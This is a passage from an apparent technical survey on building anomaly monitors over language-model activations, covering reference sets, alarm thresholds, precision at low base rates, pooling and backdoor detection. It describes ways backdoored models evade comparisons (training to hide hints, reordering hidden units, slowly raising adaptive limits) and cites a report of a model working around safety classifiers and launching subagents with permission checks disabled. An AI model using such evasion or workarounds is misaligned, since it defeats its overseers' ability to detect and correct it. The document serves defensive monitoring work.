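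WeightWatch still depends on normal traffic for its ranges. It flagged only 27% of triggered prompts for one backdoor whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to these words also appearing in the traffic used to set the ranges. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words. The method also widens a range whenever a new value falls outside it. This reduces repeated false alarms, but after one attack, an identical second attack can look normal. An operator could avoid this by reviewing flagged cases before widening the range.

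An attacker who knows which comparison the operator uses can try to defeat it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with their base models to identify the backdoor, rather than to monitor live requests. They easily defeated comparisons of activations and outputs by penalising the model during training for hinting at the backdoor on clean inputs, but this didn't affect comparisons of weights. Reordering a layer's hidden units hid the backdoor from comparisons of weights, but the other methods still worked. Comparing a model with an earlier one won't reveal a fault that the earlier model already had.

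### Building, checking and renewing a reference set

The evidence above suggests the following procedure.

1. Write down which changes should raise an alarm and which should not, and choose the type of reference accordingly. Record the model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings, since changing any of them can move normal states.
2. Collect complete conversations or runs from every domain, language and user group. Seek out rare legitimate uses, because a small random sample may contain none.
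3. Check how the model reached its results as well as the results themselves. Some of Naagarajan and Streif's tasks required no change to the database, so an agent could succeed while handing the customer over to a human, just as in many failed runs.
4. Use separate cases to fit the statistic, set the limit and test the false-alarm rate. Keep all the conversations of one user in the same part, or the test will be too easy.
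5. Score the collection, examine the highest-scoring cases by hand, and remove only confirmed anomalies.
6. Leave out one topic or user group at a time, refit the monitor, and measure the false-alarm rate on the missing group. This gives an idea of what will happen when users bring up something new. Then add a few known failures to the reference and measure how much detection suffers.
7. Build a new reference after every model update, and whenever the alarm rate changes without an obvious cause. Xie recommends suspending old guarantees after such a break until the operator has rebuilt them.
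8. Test the new reference before it replaces the old one, by scoring the same checked cases, both normal and anomalous, against each.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe an engineering precedent for the last step in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*. Digital twins are computer models that follow a physical machine as it runs. Their system detects when a twin has drifted from its machine, updates the twin on recent data, and uses the update only if a statistical test finds that the twin's predictions have improved. Engineers can automate this test because they can soon compare the predictions with what the machine did. A monitor of internal states gets no such feedback, so how well a new reference can be tested depends on the cases that people have checked. Small updates can also each pass the test and still add up to a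 large change, which is another reason to keep the original reference and measure how far each new one has moved from it.

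## False alarms, missed detections and the threshold

Once the reference set is ready, the operator has to choose the control limit, the lowest score that raises an alarm. The usual method is to keep some normal requests out of the fit, score them, and set the limit so that the chosen share of them would raise an alarm. With 200 held-out requests and a target false-alarm rate of 10% per request, the limit is the 20th-highest score.

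A threshold set from the requests used for fitting would be too low, because a statistic usually gives those requests lower scores than new ones. Distance to the nearest reference state is an extreme case. Every reference request is at distance zero from itself, so the threshold would be zero and nearly every new request would raise an alarm. Mahalanobis distance has the milder bias described earlier.

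Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn held-out scores into probabilities. The conformal p-value of a new request is

*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of held-out scores. If three of 200 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 4/201, or about 2%. Raising an alarm whenever *p* is 10% or less gives the same limit as before, the 20th-highest score.

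The method works for any distribution of scores. If a new normal request comes from the same source as the 200 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it ranks in the top 20 with probability 20/201. This assumes the requests are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The assumption fails if traffic changes after the operator collects the reference set.

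The false-alarm rate also matches the target only on average over many possible reference sets, but each operator has just one. With 200 held-out requests and a 10% target, the true rate would be between about 6% and 14% for 95% of reference sets. With a 1% target, one operator in twenty would have a true rate above 2.3%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of operators, such as 90%, at every possible limit. However, this version detects fewer anomalies.

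Sharing one set of held-out scores causes another problem when an operator combines p-values to test a whole batch of requests. If the held-out scores happen to be low, all the new p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues show that this shared error raises the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, from 5% to 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set. They also derive a correction.

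### How many alarms are real

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, follows from three numbers. If π is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all requests that are dangerous and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the normal requests that raise one.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches 60% of the dangerous requests at a 1% false-alarm rate per request raises 60 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the operator needs about 480 full-time reviewers to find those 60 requests. The table shows the effect of improving each rate separately.

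| Dangerous requests caught | False-alarm rate per request | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 0.001% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

Detecting every anomaly would barely improve precision, whereas each tenfold cut in false alarms raises it almost tenfold until false alarms are about as common as true ones.

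Base rates this low are realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with permission checks disabled. At a base rate of 0.01%, the monitor in the first row of the table would have a precision of 0.6%. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic can count only the cases its monitoring caught.

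Naagarajan and Streif make the same calculation for their monitor of AI agents. The version they use combines internal states, tool errors and the wording of the transcript, and catches 63.2% of failed runs at a 10% false-alarm rate per run. Its precision was 0.98 in their test data, where 87% of runs failed, but it falls sharply at more realistic failure rates.

| Runs that fail | Precision at 10% false alarms | Precision at 5% false alarms |
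|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

(The stricter limit catches 57.6% of failures.)

These precisions are very uncertain because the test data contained only 21 successful runs. The 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to two false alarms, and the 5% rate to one. Two false alarms in 21 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 30%, so if 5% of runs fail, precision could be from 0.10 to about 0.7.

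### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate and averages over all thresholds, but an operator looking for rare cases can use only the few thresholds that produce hardly any false alarms. The next table assumes that normal and dangerous scores have Gaussian distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 0.1% |
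| 0.95 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 54% |

With its threshold set to give 100 false alarms a day, this monitor would miss 84 of the 100 dangerous requests, even though its AUROC is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

Other distributions can give very different results for the same AUROC. Suppose a monitor scores one kind of attack, which makes up 60% of dangerous requests, above every normal request, but cannot distinguish the other 40% from normal traffic. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, yet it catches 60% of dangerous requests with no false alarms, compared with 0.1% for the Gaussian monitor in the table.

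Operators should compare monitors by the share of cases they catch at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. They can derive that rate from the number of alarms each reviewer can handle in a day. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend choosing the threshold by the number of alarms. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) develops this approach for network security and tests it on about 2,500 detectors running at once. If the model of normal traffic is correct, at most a share α of normal events will have a p-value of α or less. An operator who can review 200 alarms a day from 10 million requests would set α to 0.00002.

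The operator can use the same rule to test the model of normal traffic. If the monitor keeps raising more than 200 alarms a day, the model fits badly and needs refitting. In a safety monitor, a wave of attacks could also cause the excess, so someone should read a sample of the alarms before refitting the model.

A monitor meant to interrupt the model also has to be fast. Itkin objects to computing AUROC over all tokens because it measures how well a detector scores the average token, not how quickly it reacts. In his data, about ten in eleven hallucinated tokens come after the start of a passage, when an alarm is already late. Detection delay measures reaction speed directly, but the operator should report it with the share of cases caught.

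### False-alarm rates that the reference set can support

A conformal p-value computed from *n* held-out requests can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), however unusual the new request is. With 200 held-out requests, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If the alarm threshold is set at that minimum, 10 million requests a day would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 held-out requests. With that many, the limit is the highest score. Because the limit depends on one score, the true rate would be more than three times the target about 5% of the time. To reduce the typical error to about 30%, the operator needs around ten scores above the limit, and therefore about a million held-out requests.

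Collecting that many requests also makes it likely that dangerous ones will contaminate the sample. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100,000 contains at least one 63% of the time. If that request has the highest score, its score becomes the limit. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* proposes checking the highest-scoring cases by hand. This is still feasible with a million requests, because only the top few dozen scores determine the limit.

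Reviewing traffic in daily batches still requires a lot of held-out data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adapts the p-value limit to the number of small p-values in a batch, so that the expected share of false alarms among all alarms stays below a chosen value. Bates and colleagues prove that this works on average for conformal p-values even though they share held-out scores, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers the same result. But to flag 100 requests out of 10 million with at most half of them expected to be false alarms, their p-values must be 0.000005 or less, which requires at least 199,999 held-out requests.

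Extreme value theory offers a way to set a limit beyond the available data. The usual method, called peaks over threshold, picks a fairly high score *u* and looks only at how far the highest scores exceed it. For most distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if *u* is high enough. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones, and negative for tails that end at a maximum. If a share *p*ᵤ of normal scores exceeds *u*, the limit for a false-alarm rate α is

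limit = *u* + (σ/ξ)((*p*ᵤ/α)^ξ − 1)

*Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) describes this method as more robust than estimating the tail's shape directly from the data.

Researchers already use extreme value theory to monitor machines and networks. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the tail to the highest 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them. It warns that the chosen α is a target false-alarm rate, not a guaranteed one. Its 1% target is well within the range of its data, so the fit hardly has to extrapolate. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) detects floods of signalling messages in mobile networks and recommends rates from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, where extrapolation matters much more.

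A small error in ξ can have a large effect at such low rates. Suppose the operator has 10,000 held-out scores, fits the tail to the top 200, and wants one false alarm in 100,000. If the estimate of ξ is 0, the limit is 7.6σ above *u*. But with 200 excesses, the true ξ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.14. At 0.14, the actual false-alarm rate would be about 11 times the target. At −0.14, the limit would be higher than any normal score could ever be, and the monitor might miss attacks that a lower limit would catch for free. (This treats σ as known.)

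Extrapolation also assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the scores just above *u*. In language-model traffic, the highest 2% of scores might come mostly from long or oddly formatted questions, while one request in 50,000 contains a block of encoded data that puts the model in a different state. The 10,000 held-out requests would probably contain no such block, and the fitted tail could not predict how high such a request would score. An extreme-value fit is therefore best used to set a provisional limit, which the operator checks by counting alarms on live traffic.

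The theory also assumes that the distribution of scores stays constant. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) adapts its limit because slow changes in the distribution would otherwise make the false-alarm rate vary widely. For a safety monitor, an adaptive limit has the same weakness as a rolling reference, because an attacker can gradually raise the limit.

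### Per token, per answer and per user

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per token or per answer. If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per token and false alarms are independent across tokens, a normal answer of 120 tokens has a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of raising at least one. Flagging only 1% of such answers would require a rate of about 0.008% per token.

In practice, false alarms cluster because neighbouring tokens are correlated. If false alarms average 1.2 per answer but come in clusters of five, there are on average 0.24 clusters per answer, and only about 21% of answers contain a false alarm. The railway study mentions a measure of this clustering, the extremal index, which is roughly one divided by the average cluster size.

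An operator can control the rate of false alarms per answer directly by setting the limit from the highest token score in each held-out answer. This accounts for any correlation between token scores within an answer, but each answer counts as only one reference example. A set of 200 answers can't support a rate below 0.5% per answer, even if it contains 24,000 tokens. Long answers will also raise more false alarms than short ones, so a service with very mixed lengths may need separate limits for different lengths.

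A false alarm rate that seems low per request can still be high for a user. Someone who sends ten requests a day would get about 36 false alarms a year at a rate of 1%, and about two at 0.05%.

### Choosing a limit by cost

The best limit depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss costs *C*ₘ and a false alarm costs *C*f, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability that a request is dangerous exceeds *C*f/(*C*f + *C*ₘ). In terms of the score, this means raising an alarm when

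(frequency of the score among dangerous requests) / (its frequency among normal requests) > ((1 − π)/π) × (*C*f/*C*ₘ)

With one dangerous request in 100,000 and a miss that costs as much as 10,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 10.

Without examples of dangerous requests, the operator can't calculate the left-hand side but can still compare two limits by assuming a detection rate for each. Suppose a stricter limit cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.1% and detection from 60% to 40%. On 10 million requests with 100 dangerous ones, the stricter limit avoids 90,000 false alarms but misses 20 more dangerous requests. It is worthwhile only if one missed dangerous request does less harm than 4,500 false alarms.

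Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of misses. But attacks are rare, so a single miss changes the miss rate far more than a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, each miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

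The probe selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. At that false-alarm rate, a service handling 10 million requests a day would get 70,000 false alarms, too many to block or review by hand.

Another approach is to cap the false-alarm rate and catch as much as possible within that cap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's jailbreak defence, chose thresholds this way, allowing at most 0.5 percentage points of added false alarms on multi-turn conversations. It is easier to agree on a cap than on how bad a catastrophe would be. But measuring small rates takes a lot of data. The system's reported 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals came from 5,000 real conversations, so it reflects a difference of only about 19 conversations.

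When a miss could be catastrophic, a company may accept many false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a miss could help someone develop a biological weapon. To make false alarms less disruptive, the company sent blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Moving the threshold alone would also have let more dangerous requests through.

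According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, Fable 5's safeguards diverted around 5% of all requests. The commentary defends this policy by arguing that the realistic alternative was to use the weaker model for everything. That defence depends on diverted requests going to a fallback model, since few users would accept a plain refusal for one request in twenty.

### Two-stage review

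Two-stage review lets a lightweight monitor raise many alarms without troubling users, because a judge that uses more compute checks them first. In the example with 10 million requests, suppose the judge confirms 90% of the dangerous requests it receives and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor's 60 true alarms and 100,000 false alarms then become 54 and 100, which raises precision from 0.06% to 35%. But the judge never receives the 40 dangerous requests that the monitor missed, so the operator should set the monitor's threshold low, accepting as many false alarms as the judge can process.

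Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system treats requests below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, because using Flash on 8% of requests of similar length would cost about a twelfth as much as using it on all of them. The saving in cost is clear, but the advantage in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap.

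An anomaly statistic shouldn't use the upper threshold in the same way. A very high probe score means that a request closely resembles known attacks, but a very high anomaly score means only that the state is very unusual, so the judge should review even the highest anomaly scores.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports alarm rates from real traffic. For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran its two-stage system in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The activation probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on a small language model, and the combined score would have led to refusals for 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe flagged. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.05% refusal rate would still mean 5,000 refusals a day. Anthropic uses the same two-stage design to block harmful cybersecurity requests to Fable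 5.1, according to the model's *System Card*.

The probes in these systems were trained on labelled examples, so an anomaly statistic may not match their alarm rates, but those rates do show what a commercial service can tolerate. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting had a false-alarm rate of 12–16% per request, against a target of 10%. At that rate, it would send two to three times as much traffic to the second stage as Anthropic's probe did.

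A second stage helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. On jailbreak attempts, *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe with a text classifier worked better. But a judge that reads only text may be unable to confirm a problem visible only in the internal states. The language-model judge in Naagarajan and Streif's tests labelled almost every run a failure, so it would have confirmed nearly every false alarm.

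The operator also has to decide what happens when a check takes too long. Khatri's software library can let the request continue or abort it. Aborting is safer, but if 0.1% of checks time out on a service with 10 million requests a day, it interrupts an additional 10,000 requests a day, twice as many as a 0.05% refusal rate would.

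## Whether rare dangerous states are caught or filtered out

Anomaly monitoring depends on the hope that dangerous states, because they are rare, will stand out. That hope has four premises:

1. The reference set contains few or no examples of the dangerous state.
2. The dangerous state lies far from normal states in the features that the monitor reads.
3. Its high score survives smoothing and pooling, which reduce the scores of many tokens to one.
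4. Someone examines the alarm and recognises the danger.

The operator will recognise a dangerous state only if all four premises hold for it. If each premise held for 80% of dangerous states, independently of the others, the operator would recognise 41% of those states.

### Danger made of ordinary steps

The premise that reference sets contain few dangerous states is strongest for backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) argues that almost any collection of ordinary prompts will lack the attacker's trigger, since a backdoor is useful only if ordinary prompts don't set it off. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a reference set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. The method trains a clean public model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should still differ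 on prompts that trigger the backdoor, and the size of that difference is the anomaly score.

Common misuse does appear in the same reference set, with about ten examples if one request in 1,000 seeks help with fraud. Masking is milder than in the earlier example with 1% contamination, and an attack that would add 1,000 to T² with a clean reference still adds about 500. The premise is weakest for dangers that the operator has overlooked for months.

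A reference set can also contain every part of a dangerous case without containing the case itself. Suppose an AI agent opens a customer's file, compresses it and sends it to an outside address. Each step is common in legitimate work and only the combination is rare, so a monitor that scores steps one at a time may not flag any of them.

Kramár and colleagues tested a related problem, using conversations that begin harmlessly and turn into requests for a cyber-attack over several turns. Their selected probe missed 26% of these, compared with 9% of short attacks, although its training data included both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 9% of the short ones.

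*AERIC* (2026) targets harm that no single phrase reveals, such as a polite and supportive reply that drifts towards encouraging self-harm. Its monitor uses a model's activations as the model generates text, and on Qwen3-8B it had an AUROC of 0.71 for unsafe dialogue and 0.86 for harmful advice. If the scores for safe and unsafe dialogue were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.71 would mean catching about 6% of unsafe dialogues at a 1% false-alarm rate. Both this monitor and the Gemini probe were trained on labelled examples of harm, so a monitor trained only on normal states would probably do worse.

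A state can be unusual even when the latest step is ordinary, because the last token's state can reflect the whole conversation through attention. This is presumably how the Gemini probe caught the other 74%. *AERIC* also scores how far the state has moved from the state at the prompt, along a direction learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers. An operator without unsafe examples could still score the change from one step to the next, or the order of the steps.

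### Dangerous states that overlap with normal ones

Triggered and clean requests overlap most clearly in the two backdoored models whose bad behaviour also appears on clean requests. Min and colleagues found that the best single layer separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC of only 0.670 on Llama-3-8B and 0.666 on Qwen2.5-14B. Moving the control limit would not help much. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.67 implies catching about a quarter of triggered requests at a 10% false-alarm rate, close to the roughly 23% the monitor caught.

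Both models had the same backdoor, in which one of several triggers makes the model answer negatively. On the other two models, no more than 7% of requests with this backdoor's triggers got through, so the overlap doesn't depend on the attack alone. Ordinary testing of the model's answers is a partial remedy, because it can reveal bad behaviour that also occurs without the trigger. The problem is worse when testing misses a behaviour that also leaves little trace in the activations.

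The quirky Llama models come closer to this, since on reviews and city populations the name changed their answers but barely moved their average internal states. EleutherAI found that the separation between the models' outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation between their states, so an operator can't assume that serious misbehaviour will produce a large anomaly.

States that overlap in one set of features may still be far apart in another. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on backdoored models. A crosscoder learns one dictionary shared by the original and fine-tuned models, while the other kind learns its dictionary from the difference between the two models' activations. The difference version scored 0.40 on Kumar's measure of how well the backdoor was isolated, with no false positives in most tests,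 while the crosscoder mostly stayed below 0.02. Kumar concludes that a backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction rather than switching on a few distinct latents.

It is hard to know which features to choose. On the review task, attribution features did much worse than activations for Mistral, but EleutherAI found them substantially better for Llama, so the right choice differed between two models trained on the same task. A few examples of the dangerous state might settle the choice. When Chen and colleagues allowed 1% of anomalous data for calibration, their methods came close to the best possible performance while using only 1–2% of the autoencoder's latents. This suggests that the activations often contain the necessary information but that it is hard to find without examples. An adversary who knows which detector the operator uses may also be able to weaken it.

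### Concepts missing from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its latents from data, so it may have no latent for a concept that was absent from that data. A monitor that reads only the latents could then miss the new and dangerous states it is meant to detect. The autoencoder may also lack latents for rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may require a dictionary of a billion latents.

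*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests the worry on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model, using the "refusal direction", which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It compares two autoencoders, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One latent from the chat autoencoder reproduced the refusal direction about as well as 32 latents from the web autoencoder. The web autoencoder's closest latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, probably because web text contains many such mentions but few harmful instructions.

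The usual way to detect concepts that have no latent is to monitor the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This error should be larger when a state contains such a concept. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this idea with an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder, which learns how safety-related measurements at different layers vary together on safe inputs. The method treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack.

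In the refusal experiment, the web dictionary left 24.6% of the variance in chat activations unexplained, compared with 18.8% for the chat dictionary. That is about 30% more error, averaged over a whole kind of text that was rare in the web dictionary's training data. One missing concept would add much less. If it makes up 1% of a state's variance, losing it completely would raise the unexplained share from about 19% to 20%, and normal tokens probably differ from one another by more than that.

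A second reply is that an unfamiliar state can activate familiar latents in an unfamiliar pattern. EleutherAI's autoencoder came from the original Llama 3.1, before any quirky training, so it had no latent for Bob's false arithmetic. Counting unseen latents still detected Bob's arithmetic perfectly. Where the count failed, distances on raw activations failed too, so a missing latent was probably not the main reason for the failure.

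Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same with image classifiers. They trained autoencoders only on activations from normal images, then compared each new image's latents with the average latents for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, the average AUROC over eight collections of unfamiliar images was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for Mahalanobis distance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method missed 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the normal photographs, but 84% of images from a collection chosen to resemble the normal classes, where its AUROC was 0.73. A dangerous request that closely resembles a legitimate one may be similarly hard to detect.

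Operators can also change what the dictionary learns by changing its training data. Muhamed and colleagues started from 9,200 tokens of physics text, retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a web collection, and continued training an existing autoencoder on them. The retrained autoencoder covered many more rare physics terms. The same method could add latents for known subjects of concern, such as weapons, but the operator has to identify the subject first. For unknown dangers, it would make more sense to train the dictionary on unchecked traffic, which may contain some of them, and use trusted data only to learn which latents are normal.

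### Pooling the scores of a long request

A monitor that scores every token still has to decide whether to raise an alarm on the whole request. Pooling turns the token scores into one number, and the common rules treat a brief signal very differently:

- The mean averages all the token scores.
- The highest moving average runs an EWMA along the text and keeps its peak.
- The highest window average takes the mean of every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the largest.
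- The maximum keeps the single highest token score.

Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens, and in normal operation their scores are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dangerous passage raises the scores of ten consecutive tokens by 3. The mean score over the whole request rises by 10 × 3/10,000 = 0.003. The normal standard deviation of that mean is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the change is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

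Taking the maximum doesn't dilute the burst, but the highest of 10,000 normal scores can also be large. Keeping false alarms to 1% of requests requires a threshold of 4.75. Each token in the burst then has a 4% chance of crossing it, so the monitor catches the burst about a third of the time. Averaging over a ten-token window works much better, because the average of ten normal scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32, which puts the burst's average of 3 more than nine standard deviations above normal.

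The next table compares this burst with a one-token spike and a slight rise over the whole request. Each rule's limit is set for a 1% false-alarm rate per request. The EWMA gives the latest token a weight of 0.5.

| Change in the token scores | Mean | Window of 10 | EWMA | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token rises by 6 | 1% | 2% | 68% | 89% |
| Ten consecutive tokens rise by 3 | 2% | Over 99% | Over 95% | 34% |
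| All 10,000 tokens rise by 0.05 | Over 99% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Longer requests make the problem worse. If the operator keeps the maximum's limit at 4.75 and requests grow to a million tokens, 63% of normal requests will raise an alarm. Raising the limit to 5.6 brings false alarms back to 1%, but the maximum then catches the ten-token burst only about 5% of the time, while the window still catches it almost always.

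Kramár and colleagues observed the same pattern on Gemini. They built prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. In the attack version, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They trained the probes on labelled attacks, so the table is evidence about pooling, not about how well an anomaly statistic would do.

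| Probe and pooling | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention, weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, highest window average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |

An attention probe learns to give more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but in a very long prompt the other tokens can still outweigh them. If ten harmful tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of any other token, they make up 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1% in a prompt of 900,000.

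Part of the increase in false alarms arises because Kramár and colleagues chose the limits on shorter prompts and applied them unchanged to the long ones. Separate limits for long prompts would reduce the maximum's false alarms, though it would then miss some attacks. Training an attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem, with 1.2% false alarms and 1.3% missed attacks, but at 22 times the training cost. For an anomaly statistic, the equivalent step is to include enough long requests in the reference set, which is much easier than finding long attacks.

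The maximum may be even less suitable for anomaly scores than for probes. A probe trained on attacks has learned to ignore many harmless oddities, while an anomaly statistic may give a high score to any strange token, such as a rare symbol or a fragment of encoded data. A long document is likely to contain at least one such token. A short window reduces the effect of isolated tokens and keeps most of the signal from a harmful sentence.

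Pooling over layers can also lose a signal. On Qwen2.5-14B, detection of one of Min and colleagues' backdoors reached an AUROC of 0.989 at the best layer, near the end of the network, but the monitor that combined all 48 layers missed 10% of the triggered requests.

### What happens to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if reviewers can tell it apart from false alarms. Because dangerous requests are rare in real traffic, most alarms are false, and many come from legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones. The selected Gemini probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but on 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions made up 5% of traffic, they would cause about a third of all false alarms. Reviewers who repeatedly dismiss harmless security questions may well start to dismiss real attacks too.

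New kinds of traffic can fill the queue even faster. If a product launch brings in customers whose requests make up 1% of the 10 million received each day, and the monitor flags all of them, reviewers will get 100,000 extra alarms a day. One solution is to group similar alarms and examine a few from each group, so that a small group of dangerous requests gets as much attention as a large harmless one. This works only if the dangerous requests form their own group.

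Some operators also discard unusual cases automatically, and the effect depends on where they do it. Removing a dangerous state from the reference set makes later ones easier to detect, but removing it from the traffic to be scored hides it. Clipping can also hide a dangerous state by accident. If the software caps every feature at five standard deviations before adding up the squares, a feature 50 standard deviations from normal adds 25 to the score instead of 2,500. With 4,096 features, an extra 25 is well within the score's normal variation.

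The Antarctic ozone hole is a famous but disputed example of such filtering. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985 from ground measurements. The NASA scientists involved deny the popular story that a NASA satellite had recorded it earlier but the software had thrown out the low readings as errors. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the software flagged readings too far outside its range of standard ozone profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units (a measure of total ozone). Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, prints a letter in which McPeters puts the limit at 180 units and says that the software never simply threw data out.

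The team processed the October 1983 data in the middle of 1984 and noticed a sudden increase in flags. To see whether the satellite was faulty, they checked its data against the only ground measurements they had for that month, from the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite had measured less than 180, but the station was wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths. The satellite team became confident only after checking data from October 1984, and submitted a summary to a conference that December.

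Joseph Farman, who led the British work, gave a less flattering account. He said in an interview that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. A reader quotes the interview in a comment below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Even by Farman's account, NASA kept the readings and could go back to them. The accounts disagree about the fourth premise, how soon people paid attention.

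The case suggests that operators monitoring AI models should store flagged states instead of deleting them, and treat a sudden rise in the number of alarms as an alarm in itself. They should also choose second opinions carefully, because a judge that reads only the transcript could mislead them, as data from the South Pole station misled NASA.

### Matching the statistic to the state

The best statistic depends on how long the dangerous state lasts, how many features it affects, and whether it lies outside the normal range.

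| Kind of state | Statistic to try |
|---|---|
| Brief, in a few features | A limit on each feature, then the maximum over tokens |
| Brief, in many features | T² for each token, then the highest average over a short window |
| Lasting, in a few features | A CUSUM on each feature |
| Lasting, in many features | A CUSUM on T², or its mean over the request |
| In the gap between groups of normal states | Mixture density or local outlier factor |
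| Closer to the average than normal states are | A lower limit on T² |
| Ordinary steps in an unusual order | The improbability of each step given the one before |
| Overlapping with normal states | Different features, or a probe once there are labelled cases |

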